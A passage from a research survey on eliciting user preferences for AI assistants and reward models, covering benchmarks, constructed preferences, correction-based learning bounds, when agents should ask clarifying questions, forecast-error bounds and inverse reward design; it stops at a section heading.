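*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on diverse preferences. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses in different styles and prompts that call for one style or another. The best of 24 reward models ranked pairs correctly 69.97% of the time and chose the best response from the full set 49.27% of the time. On reasoning tasks, the best accuracy among models that output a single score fell to 65.85% for pairs and 41.96% for the full set. These results show that current models often misjudge diverse preferences, but not how much of the error comes from the change of domain, because the benchmark has no matching score on familiar preferences.

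Pretraining on general data can make up for a shortage of preference labels. *GRAM* (2025) pretrained a reward model on 100,000 general examples without preference labels, including some summaries, then trained it on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. The model reached an accuracy of 74.7%, against 56.5% for a reward model without the pretraining. This suggests that an assistant that can ask only five questions will have to get most of its information about a new subject from sources other than its owner's answers.

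Every health state in a value set is a combination of the same five dimensions, whether or not people were asked about it, so researchers can list the possible states and spread their questions evenly across them. This is an advantage over reward models, which have to learn which features of a response matter. If the preferred answers in the training data happen to be longer, the model may learn to reward length, and the developers have no list of dimensions to help them notice.

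### Is there a preference to learn in advance?

A person's preferences may not exist until someone asks about them, which is a more basic problem than inferring the rest of their preferences from a few. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences during elicitation, so ways of asking that should be equivalent give systematically different answers.

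The best-known examples are preference reversals. A person might choose a 90% chance of winning £10 over a 10% chance of winning £80, and then put a higher price on the second gamble. The choice implies more utility for the first gamble and the price implies more for the second, so no single utility function fits both answers. Theories of rational choice assume that the method of asking shouldn't affect the order of preference, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a book also called *The Construction of Preference*, treat reversals as violations of that assumption.

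Because the differences are systematic, asking more questions won't average them out. If a system asks only for prices, the answers may never reveal a problem, and its estimate will converge on a utility function that describes how the person answers pricing questions.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept the objection. They compare measuring preferences to architecture, where the interviewer helps to build a set of values, rather than archaeology, where the values already exist and are dug up. They conclude that some ways of building values are better than others. The UK health study took a step in this direction by showing people the ranking implied by their ten answers and excluding any values they said they would reconsider.

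The main reply to the claim that people invent their preferences when asked is that some trade-offs are stable enough to predict answers that were not used to fit the model. In both of Yang's studies, ratings of a few health states predicted the average ratings of the rest fairly well, and in the larger study, 25 states were enough to predict the ratings of all 3,125. A model that only adds up fixed amounts for pain, mobility and so on would be unlikely to do this if people had no stable preferences behind their ratings.

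This evidence answers only part of the objection. Within each study, people answered the asked and unasked questions by the same method, so any distortion from the method would affect both sets of answers and go unnoticed. Yang notes that rating scales have in the past produced values close to those from time trade-off, which is somewhat reassuring. But the size of the difference between the old and new UK value sets suggests that the choice of method and model may still matter a lot.

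The figures are also averages over a hundred or more people. One person's answers can be much less stable than the average, and an assistant working for that person can't average them with other people's. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, built a separate value set for each of 874 people and checked it against three choices not used to build it. A household assistant could do the same check by asking a few more questions.

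Simon (2008) offers evidence for both sides. People's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, as if to support it, and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The shift supports Slovic, since deciding changed what people said they wanted. The return suggests that people also had more lasting preferences, and that asking well before a decision might capture these better than asking during it.

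A designer needs to know whether the influences on a person's answers will also be present when the system acts. If an assistant will later choose between options for someone, a preference for quiet hotels that appears both when the person compares hotels and when they name a price is probably safe to reuse. If the two methods give conflicting answers, the assistant's model of how people answer is wrong, and the assistant shouldn't become more confident until it finds out which answer better predicts the choices the person is happy with afterwards.

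## Should the system ask now or wait for the task?

Health services have to collect preferences in advance because they can't interview the public every time someone develops a new drug. A household assistant could instead wait and ask when each request arrives, but the downside of waiting depends on the decision and on whether the user is there to answer.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

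Amin and colleagues analyse a form of waiting in which the system never asks questions. It proposes behaviour for each task, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour only if the proposal loses more than a tolerance ε. The system can't use binary search because it doesn't choose the tasks. The analysis even allows an adversary to choose them.

The unknown reward function consists of $d$ numbers between −1 and 1, one for each state or, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, one for each feature. The system keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions) that is certain to contain the true reward function, and uses it as follows:

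1. It takes the centre of the ellipsoid as its current guess and proposes the behaviour that is best under that guess.
2. If the person corrects it, it compares the two behaviours. The person's is better under the true reward function, but the system's was at least as good under the guess. The truth must therefore lie on one particular side of a flat cut through the centre.
3. It discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the half that remains.

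Suppose a delivery robot guesses that crossing grass is as bad as one minute of delay, so it crosses a lawn to save two minutes. If the user objects and the robot is sure of its other weights, it can discard its guess and every lower penalty for grass.

The proof that the corrections run out compares two volumes. Each correction multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, which is a reduction of at least 4.4% when $d$ is 10. But the ellipsoid can't shrink forever. The person steps in only when the loss exceeds ε, and a reward function within ε/2 of the truth in every component can't be wrong by that much about any two behaviours. No cut ever removes such a function. The system starts with a ball of radius $\sqrt d$, and what survives always contains a ball of radius ε/4. The number of mistakes $M$ therefore satisfies

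$$M \le 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

For 10 numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. The tolerance is a twentieth of the range of possible average rewards, so these are moderately serious errors. A user who corrected the system once a week could still be correcting it after 20 years. The bound holds however many tasks arrive, but it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen.

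Amin and colleagues also prove that any method must make on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary sets tasks that each depend on one of the $d$ numbers, and adjusts the known task reward so that the system has about an even chance of being wrong. After the adversary has gone through all $d$ numbers, the system's uncertainty about each has roughly halved, and the adversary starts again with finer distinctions. For 10 numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof guarantees only 5 mistakes on average, far below the upper bound of 1,065. Ordinary households don't choose tasks to make their robots fail, so the number of mistakes in practice could be much lower than the upper bound.

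The system may never identify the reward function, and it doesn't need to. If the same task comes up every day, the system can keep copying a single demonstration. It wouldn't learn most of its owner's preferences, but its tasks wouldn't depend on them. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the system's estimate of the reward function must be within ε of the truth in every component. But a system that doesn't choose its tasks can't make sure it reaches that point. A robot that has gone a year without a correction may have faced only similar tasks.

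This protocol is demanding because the person must notice when a proposal is bad, even though they only have to say whether it is good enough. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for choosing a sandwich, but not for choosing a pension plan whose poor returns only become apparent decades later.

The person also has to start the demonstration from the right place. If the robot takes a wrong turn in the hallway and the owner starts again from the front door, the owner may never reach the spot where the robot went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over at that spot. Because a single demonstration can turn out well or badly by chance, the system pools a batch of demonstrations before each cut, which increases the bound on mistakes by a factor of order 1/ε².

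### How much loss can corrections prevent?

Some systems can learn from choices that people would make anyway. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, use the example of a map service that recommends a route and then records which one the driver takes. The driver doesn't have to answer a question or stage a demonstration, and the service gets feedback on every trip, including those where its recommendation was nearly right.

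For this kind of feedback, *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) proves an upper bound on mistakes of the same order as Amin and colleagues' lower bound. The method keeps a list of candidate utility functions at several levels of precision. Each candidate votes for the options it rates as good enough, and the system picks the option with the largest weighted vote. After seeing the person's choice, the system deletes the candidates that rated that choice as bad, and doubles the weight of those that rated it as good enough but rated the system's pick as bad.

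Under Dewasurendra's theorem, at most 80 choices lose more than 1/32 of the largest possible loss when there are 10 preference weights. That is far below 1,065, but the comparison is rough because the two papers scale rewards differently. The obstacle is computation, since the list could contain about 7 × 10²² candidates at the precision this example needs.

Counting mistakes also treats a slightly slow route and a missed flight alike if both exceed the tolerance. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total loss instead. Its polynomial-time algorithm keeps that loss below $13\sqrt d$ for $d$ weights, however many tasks arrive. No method can do better than order $\sqrt d$. With 10 weights, the bound is about 40. A single choice can lose at most 2, so the total could still equal about 20 of the worst possible choices. *Efficient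 Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, gave an efficient algorithm with a bound proportional to $d$.

Gupta and colleagues' guarantee requires only that each choice be at least as good, by the person's own standards, as the system's recommendation. A driver who takes a route no worse than the recommended one satisfies this, even if a better route exists, but one who takes a worse route out of habit doesn't. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that a cut based on a poor choice can exclude the person's true utility function. The ellipsoid method cannot restore it. Dewasurendra gives a version that down-weights candidate utility functions instead of deleting them, and its extra loss is at most proportional to the total loss in the person's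 own choices.

All of these guarantees allow for some bad decisions while the system learns. That is acceptable when choosing routes or restaurants, where a mistake means a few lost minutes or a dull meal. For a decision that comes up once and can't be undone, the system needs to know the person's preference before it acts.

### Late answers and absent users

A system that waits for the task can still ask before acting, but it has to ask early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for each of 84 tasks and supplied it after language-model agents had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. The missing piece was sometimes the goal, such as whether a quarterly report should use fiscal or calendar quarters, and sometimes an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the chance that at least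 one of three attempts succeeded, for two of the three sets of tasks.

| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
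| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 30% of the work brought only about a quarter of the benefit of learning it after 10%. In the code-repair tasks, learning the goal after 90% of the work was still much better than never learning it, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. In the office tasks, success was too rare to show a clear effect of timing. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the differences between neighbouring columns are uncertain.

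When the agents could choose when to ask, they tended to ask late. In 100 sessions per model on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently. The missing details were specific to a single request rather than lasting preferences, but in either case an agent that builds the wrong thing while it waits wastes its work.

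An agent loses less while waiting for an answer if it has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who is only sometimes available and has to answer questions from many agents. While a question is pending, an agent can do the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer, such as extracting suppliers' prices. It can also search existing records, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer there.

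Sometimes the system has to act before anyone can answer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes this as a game in which the system learns nothing about the true reward function until a certain time, when it learns the function in full. In the meantime, it can try to keep options open. Suppose an assistant has to book a hotel while its user is on a flight, and thinks the user is equally likely to want a quiet hotel or a central one. The right hotel is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so an ordinary booking has an expected value of 0.5. If a refundable booking costs an extra 0.05 and there is an 80% chance of hearing from the user before the cancellation deadline, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.85.

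These costs can be put into one comparison. Suppose a task has probability $p$ of arriving, and an answer would improve it by $g$ and cost $c$ to get. The user is available when the task arrives with probability $a$, and asking then holds up the task at a cost of $w$. If nobody is available, the system acts without the answer and gains nothing. The expected net gains are

$$\text{ask now: } \; pg - c \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } \; pa\,(g - c - w)$$

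When $g = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, asking now gains 0.40. If the user is always available and the task can wait, waiting gains 0.45, because the system doesn't have to ask if the task never comes. If the user is available only 80% of the time and the delay reduces the gain by 0.05, waiting gains only 0.34, so the system should ask now.

### Preferences that no single task justifies asking about

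Waiting has another drawback when a system values each question only by how much it helps the current task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a web agent that doesn't know whether its user prefers aisle or window seats. Asking carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking would lose 0.10 on any single flight, so the agent never asks, even if the user flies every week. But asking is worthwhile whenever the user will make more than three bookings. Over four flights, for example, the answer gains 0.20, which exceeds the penalty.

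Their method, Active Preference Acquisition, counts these repeated gains in its score for a missing preference $m$:

$$\mathrm{Score}(m) = \sum_f n_f\,R(m,f)\,I(m,f) \;-\; \lambda\,C_{\text{ask}}(m) \;-\; \beta\,C_{\text{risk}}(m)$$

Here $f$ is a family of tasks, such as flight bookings or restaurant reservations, and $n_f$ is the number of them the agent expects. A language model uses the user's history to estimate how common each family will be. $R$ is the share of sample tasks in the family where the preference matters, and $I$ is the average improvement in those tasks from knowing it. The agent calculates $I$ by solving three sample tasks per family with and without each possible answer. The last two terms are the effort of answering and the privacy risk of disclosing the information, weighted by λ and β.

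Before the first task, and again as each task arrives, the agent asks the question with the highest score per unit of asking cost. It stops when no score is positive or it has used up the asking budget for that interaction, and keeps the remaining questions for later.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a benchmark they built, with 16 families of tasks in travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work. Each synthetic user had 27 attributes, and about half of these were unknown to the agent at the start. Some attributes, such as favourite colour, affected none of the tasks. A simulated user answered questions truthfully but refused the most sensitive ones, and refused questions still counted towards the asking cost. The table gives averages for 180 test users over ten tasks. Net utility is the total utility of the tasks, minus 0.5 times the asking cost, minus 0.25 times the risk cost.

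| What the agent asked about | Questions | Task utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Whatever the current task justified | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Whatever future reuse justified | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| The best choice given the hidden answers and actual future tasks (oracle) | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Asking everything scored lower than asking nothing, but this depends on the weights the researchers chose. If the weight on asking effort were below about 0.16 instead of 0.5, asking everything would score higher than asking nothing. Even with that weight at zero, it would still score lower than the reuse method, because the extra risk penalty exceeds the extra task utility.

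The reuse method also did better than having the language model rank the unknown facts by how much they were worth knowing. The ranking policy asked 11.3 questions, including one about every unknown attribute that never affected a task, and its net utility was only 5.631.

The advantage over current-task valuation is much less certain. The difference is 0.091, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.174. After a Holm correction, which raises p-values to account for the number of comparisons, the p-value is 0.0615, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

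### Does the advantage grow with more tasks?

If these questions are worthwhile because their answers can be reused, the reuse method's advantage should grow with the number of tasks. It did slightly worse than current-task valuation over one, three or five tasks, but better by an average of 0.175 over 20. The difference over 20 tasks wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.247), but the growth in the advantage from one task to 20 was (p = 0.033).

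The result is clearer for the users it should affect most. Over 20 tasks, 576 missing preferences were worth asking about, but 198 of them would not have been worth asking about for any single task. Those 198 preferences belonged to 120 of the 180 users. Among these 120 users, the reuse method's advantage was 0.263 (corrected p = 0.021). Over ten tasks, the corresponding group had 71 users, and the advantage was 0.148, which was not significant.

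Wang and colleagues also generated 16,560 more users and kept the 60 with the most preferences of this kind. The advantage for these users across 20 tasks was 1.296. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when such preferences are common, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be for the average user, who has fewer of them.

When the agent valued questions only for the current task, it acquired only 10 of the 198 preferences, in each case because an earlier answer had made the question more valuable. For example, learning which cuisine a user liked was at first worth at most 0.070 in a single task, below its weighted cost of 0.075. Once the agent knew how far the user would travel to a restaurant, the cuisine question was worth 0.095, so the agent asked it.

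The reuse method acquired 159 of the 198, while the oracle acquired 89 and gained more from them. The method therefore still asks too many questions. Across all 180 users over ten tasks, about 39% of its questions never improved a task, compared with 3% of the oracle's. The experiment can't show how much of this gap is due to poor forecasts, since the oracle is also given the answers in advance.

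One comparison suggests better forecasts wouldn't have helped much here. When Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's estimates with equal weights for all 16 families, net utility was 6.760, compared with 6.755 for the full method. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.053 to 0.053, so the forecasts could have added little.

The researchers suggest two explanations but tested neither. The benchmark's tasks may be spread so evenly across families that equal weights are already close to correct. A forecast would help more with a person whose tasks are uneven, such as someone who flies every week and never eats out. Or the forecasts may be poor, because they came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers prompted but didn't train for forecasting.

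The study also didn't test the method on real people, who give vague answers, change their minds and get annoyed. Its penalties for asking questions are numbers in a simulation, so a deployed assistant would need another way to find out how much its questions bother people.

### Counting future uses without asking early

A system can take future tasks into account and still wait to ask. In the seat example, the agent could wait until the user first books a flight, then ask because more flights are likely to follow. Suppose the user is equally likely to make four bookings or none.

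| Policy | Net gain with four bookings | Net gain with none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the current booking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask before any booking | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Ask at the first booking, counting all four | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |

Asking about flights early wastes the question if the user never flies. Waiting for the first booking avoids this and loses nothing, as long as the user is there to answer. The booking is also evidence that the user flies, so the agent can forecast better than before.

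The oracle in Wang and colleagues' benchmark never asked about a reuse-dependent preference before a task first needed it. The researchers had programmed it to wait whenever asking early and asking late were equally good, so this shows that early questions were unnecessary for these preferences, not that they were harmful. The result follows largely from the benchmark's design, in which a question carries the same penalty whenever the agent asks it, simulated users are always available, and delay doesn't harm the tasks. In the comparison above, that means $a$ is 1 and $w$ is 0, so asking early has little benefit.

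The limit on questions per interaction occasionally made it worthwhile to ask early. In one case, a restaurant task depended on both how far the user would travel and their budget for the meal. Those questions counted 0.2 and 0.4 toward a limit of 0.5 per interaction, so the oracle asked about distance one task earlier. It did something similar only once more across all 180 users, who had ten tasks each. Such cases would be much more common with a person who will answer one question a day but not five at once.

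The practical method didn't separate these two ideas as cleanly. Unlike current-task valuation, it could ask questions before the first task, and it asked about 92 of the 198 reuse-dependent preferences before they were first needed. Its score also left out the current task's value. At the first of four flight bookings, the score would include only the remaining three, whose combined value exactly equals the 0.15 deducted for asking, so the method wouldn't ask. When Wang and colleagues added the current task's value to the score, net utility rose by about 0.04 over five tasks or fewer but fell slightly over 10 and 20.

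They didn't test a practical policy that accounts for the reuse of answers but always waits to ask a question until a task first needs the answer. Comparing that policy with theirs would show what asking early adds. The test would need to include times when users are away as a task arrives, because answers collected earlier are most likely to matter then.

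## What does a wrong guess about future tasks cost?

Asking before the tasks arrive means relying on a forecast of them, which can be wrong. The example with tastes A and B is small enough to calculate the resulting loss exactly. The system can ask one question. If $p$ is the probability of a type-1 task, the kind that depends on A, then a question about A is worth $0.5p$ and a question about B is worth $2(1-p)$.

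Suppose the designer guesses that $p$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. The system asks about A, which is worth 0.25, when asking about B would have been worth 1.00, so it loses 0.75. If the designer guesses 0.5 and the truth is 0.9, the system asks about B and gets 0.20 instead of 0.45, a loss of 0.25. Both guesses are off by 0.4, but the first loses three times as much because it makes the system neglect the task with the higher stakes. If the designer guesses 0.1 and the truth is 0.75, the error is larger but nothing is lost, because the system still asks the right question.

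A designer who knows nothing about $p$ can compare fixed rules by their regret, which here means the value lost compared with the better of the two questions.

| Rule | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask about A | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask about B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ask about A with probability 0.2, otherwise B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

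The last rule has the lowest worst-case expected regret. If the system asks about A with probability $r$, its expected regret is $2r$ when every task is type 2 and $0.5(1-r)$ when every task is type 1. Both equal 0.4 when $r=0.2$. The regret is lower for mixes of the two types, and it falls to zero at $p=0.8$, where the two questions are worth the same. But 0.4 is an average over the random choice, and a person who is asked about A still has a regret of 2 if every task is type 2. A designer might therefore prefer always to ask about B and accept a worst case of 0.5.

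### How much a bad forecast can lose

A similar calculation works for any set of tasks and questions. Let $P$ be the true task distribution, $\hat P$ the designer's guess, and δ the total variation distance between them. If every question is worth between 0 and $V$ in every task, replacing $P$ with $\hat P$ changes a question's average value by at most $\delta V$. The change reaches $\delta V$ when the guess moves a share δ of the probability from tasks where the question is worthless to tasks where it is worth $V$.

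Let $q^*$ be the best question under the true distribution and $\hat q$ the one the system asks because it is best under the guess. The loss splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_P v(q^*) - \mathbb{E}_P v(\hat q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P v(q^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P} v(q^*)}_{\le\,\delta V} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P} v(q^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P} v(\hat q)}_{\le\,0} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P} v(\hat q) - \mathbb{E}_P v(\hat q)}_{\le\,\delta V}$$

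The middle part can't be positive, because $\hat q$ is the best question under the guess. The loss is therefore at most $2\delta V$. Penalties for asking don't change the bound, since they are the same whichever task arrives. The bound also holds for choosing between whole interviews, if $V$ is the most that any interview could be worth.

No smaller multiple of $\delta V$ bounds the loss in every problem. Suppose there are two tasks and two questions. The first question is worth $V$ in the first task and nothing in the second, and the reverse is true of the second question. If the guessed probability of the first task is just above 50% and the true probability is $\delta$ lower, the system asks the wrong question and loses almost $2\delta V$.

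In the A/B example, $V$ is 2 and δ is 0.4, so the bound is 1.6, about twice the larger loss. The exact loss depends on how far ahead the chosen question was under the guess. Asking about B is better than asking about A by 2 in a type-2 task and worse by 0.5 in a type-1 task, so moving 0.1 of probability from one type to the other changes the difference between the questions by 0.25. With $p$ guessed at 0.9, A is ahead by 0.25. An error of 0.4 in the guess changes the difference by 1.0 and leaves A behind by 0.75.

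A designer can make the same calculation before the interview to see how accurate the forecast needs to be. With a guess of 0.9, A is the right choice if the guess is no more than 0.1 too high, and with a guess of 0.5, B is the right choice if the guess is no more than 0.3 too low. If the designer isn't confident of getting that close, hedging is probably worthwhile.

### Giving a task too little weight, or none

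The bound is the same for all errors of equal size, but their effects differ greatly once the system can ask more questions. Suppose the true probability of a type-1 task is 0.5 and there is no penalty for asking questions.

| Designer's guess for $p$ | Loss with one question | Loss with two questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With a guess of 0.9, the system asks about A first and then about B, so a second question removes the whole loss. If the guess is 1.0, the system calculates that asking about B has no value, so it would never do so. Even if allowed many questions, it would use them all on ever finer details of taste A. The loss grows from 0.75 to 1.00 because a system with a better forecast would have benefited from the second question.

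Asking more questions corrects a wrong weight only if the system keeps asking until it reaches a fixed limit. Many systems instead stop when no question seems worth its penalty. With a penalty of 0.3 and a guess of 0.9, the question about B appears to be worth only 0.20, so the system never asks it and misses a net gain of 0.70. The system does ask about A, but that question is really worth only 0.25, so asking it results in a net loss of 0.05.

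Failing to anticipate a task does little harm if it depends on the same few preferences as the expected tasks, as in the health surveys. The omission is dangerous when the task depends on a preference that no expected task involves.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that trying to avoid omissions by thinking harder about what could happen can be hopeless. In its model, a designer fixes a reward function before anyone knows the environment, and a very capable agent then learns the environment and maximises that function. The reward function has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable, because any single one may turn out not to be.

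If no outcome is attainable with a probability above α, the information that the reward function must carry about the designer's preferences is at least

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v_0)\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest performance the designer would call safe, $v_0$ is slightly above what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward function, and Bern($x$) is a yes/no event with probability $x$. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $v_0$ is 0.01, the KL divergence is about 2.3 bits. If α is one in a million, the designer would need to supply about 2.3 million bits, which takes at least that many yes/no answers.

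The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. This is rarely true of human preferences, and if it were, a five-part health questionnaire would be useless. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share one reward, but argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more gradual kinds of similarity to future work. The result is therefore a stronger warning for settings where preferences about new situations can't be inferred from earlier ones than for a household where most requests resemble earlier ones.

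### Hedging the forecast

The simplest hedge is to mix some broad questions into a targeted interview. The designer takes a small share ε of the probability away from the forecast and spreads it over every task the system can describe, which gives some weight to any of those tasks the forecast left out. If the forecast was right, the bound above limits the resulting loss to $2\varepsilon V$. In the A/B example, taking 10% from a guess of 1.0 and dividing it equally between the two types lowers the guess to 0.95. The question about B then appears to be worth 0.10, so the system asks it second if there is no penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.3, ε would have to be above 0.3 for the system to ask it. Setting aside a fixed number of broad questions avoids this problem.

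A rough forecast may be good enough, as it was for Wang and colleagues' web agent and in Bickford Smith and colleagues' digit experiments.

The designer can also choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret over a range of plausible distributions. Boutilier and colleagues apply this criterion, minimax regret, to unknown utility functions. It was used in the table of fixed rules with $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1. If the designer is sure that $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the best rule asks about A with probability 0.25 and its expected regret is at most 0.19. The result depends only on the ends of the range, however unlikely they are, and the rule still asks no questions about a task that every distribution in the range omits.

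The system can also save questions until the task arrives. If it saves its only question and the person is available with probability $a$, the question is worth $a\,[0.5p + 2(1-p)]$, because the system always asks about the taste that matters. Its regret is at most $2(1-a)$ compared with the best question it could have asked in advance. That is lower than the randomised rule's 0.4 whenever the person is available more than 80% of the time, and the system doesn't need to forecast $p$. Saving a question is also the only one of these hedges that helps with a task the designer couldn't have described.

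### Noticing that a task is unforeseen

Saving a question for later helps only if the system can detect when it needs to ask. A reward function assigns a number to every situation its features can describe, including those the designer never considered, and a robot that takes these numbers literally will act on them with full confidence.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a stated reward function only as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. The robot should infer nothing about her view of lava from this omission, because its behaviour in her lava-free test environment would have satisfied her whether she hates lava, likes it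 or doesn't care.

Their method uses the logistic model again, this time for the choice of a reward function. If Alice's true weights are $w$, the probability that she writes down the weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\big]\Big)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory ξ that the robot would follow if it maximised $\tilde w$. Alice is likely to write down weights that produce behaviour she truly values in that environment. Bayes' rule then turns her stated weights into a belief about her true ones. The belief becomes narrower for dirt and grass but stays as wide as it started for lava.

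Maximising expected reward would waste this information, because it gives the same result as planning with the average reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions from its belief and score each step by the lowest reward any of them gives. This method needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst case. In their preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average of the features in the training environment, which in effect makes the robot prefer what is familiar.

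They tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate sensor reading for each terrain. In the harder ones, it had only 50 numbers describing each square, none of which was designed to indicate lava. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. When two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, it coped by heading for a target that registered on both.

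All the methods did much worse when the designer based the rewards on the output of a terrain classifier. The classifier had learned only dirt, grass and target, so it labeled each lava square as one of those, sometimes as target. The robot can't be cautious about lava that the classifier has already labeled as something familiar.

### Asking about what the stated reward left open

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important, and later work added them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the right flight from a practice list, a $7 daytime nonstop. This requires her to penalise layovers but not overnight flights, so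 the assistant buys an overnight flight from the next list.

Inverse reward design alone would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, because the best option doesn't reveal Alice's preference about them. The active version has her compare two poor options, reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight from the practice list and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but by choosing the second, she shows that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

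In simulations with 100 test environments, choosing from small sets of reward functions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions for their information gain improved the results further. But the practice list did contain overnight flights, and Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment altogether.

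He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, therefore change the environment too. Their system proposes a new driving scene, the designer writes a reward function that works there, and the system updates its belief about the reward weights. Ideally, it would choose the scenes that prevent the most regret after deployment, but the deployment scenes are unknown, so it maximises information gain over all the reward weights. In simulated tests, this led to lower regret than choosing scenes at random or choosing those with the most nearby traffic. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, such as an almost empty road where the current reward function made the car crash.

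They also had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards over four rounds. The proposed scenes led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than the other two methods. Some scenes also exposed bad driving that broke none of the seven rules the researchers checked, such as narrowly missing another car. The method still depends on what the designer can simulate, and He and Dragan warn that the robot may fail in unanticipated ways if deployment differs drastically from development.

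The system in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) keeps asking questions after deployment. It collects the environments it meets into batches and asks about each batch before moving on. In one simulation, each new batch introduced features that earlier batches lacked. The system reached optimal performance after about 40 belief updates, each based on one answer about one environment, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Not knowing the features in advance therefore took about ten extra answers on this small grid. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the simulated person was always available and could judge reward functions accurately.

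New answers may also contradict old ones. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a person who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Applying Bayes' rule to both sources can produce a confident but meaningless belief, because every candidate reward function makes one source extremely unlikely. They recommend retreating to a broader belief that covers both possibilities and the trade-offs in between. If the system will act in a new environment, the belief has to include the true reward function, not just one that led to the right behaviour before. But keeping more possibilities open makes the belief less useful for deciding what to do.

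### Checking whether the old answers are enough

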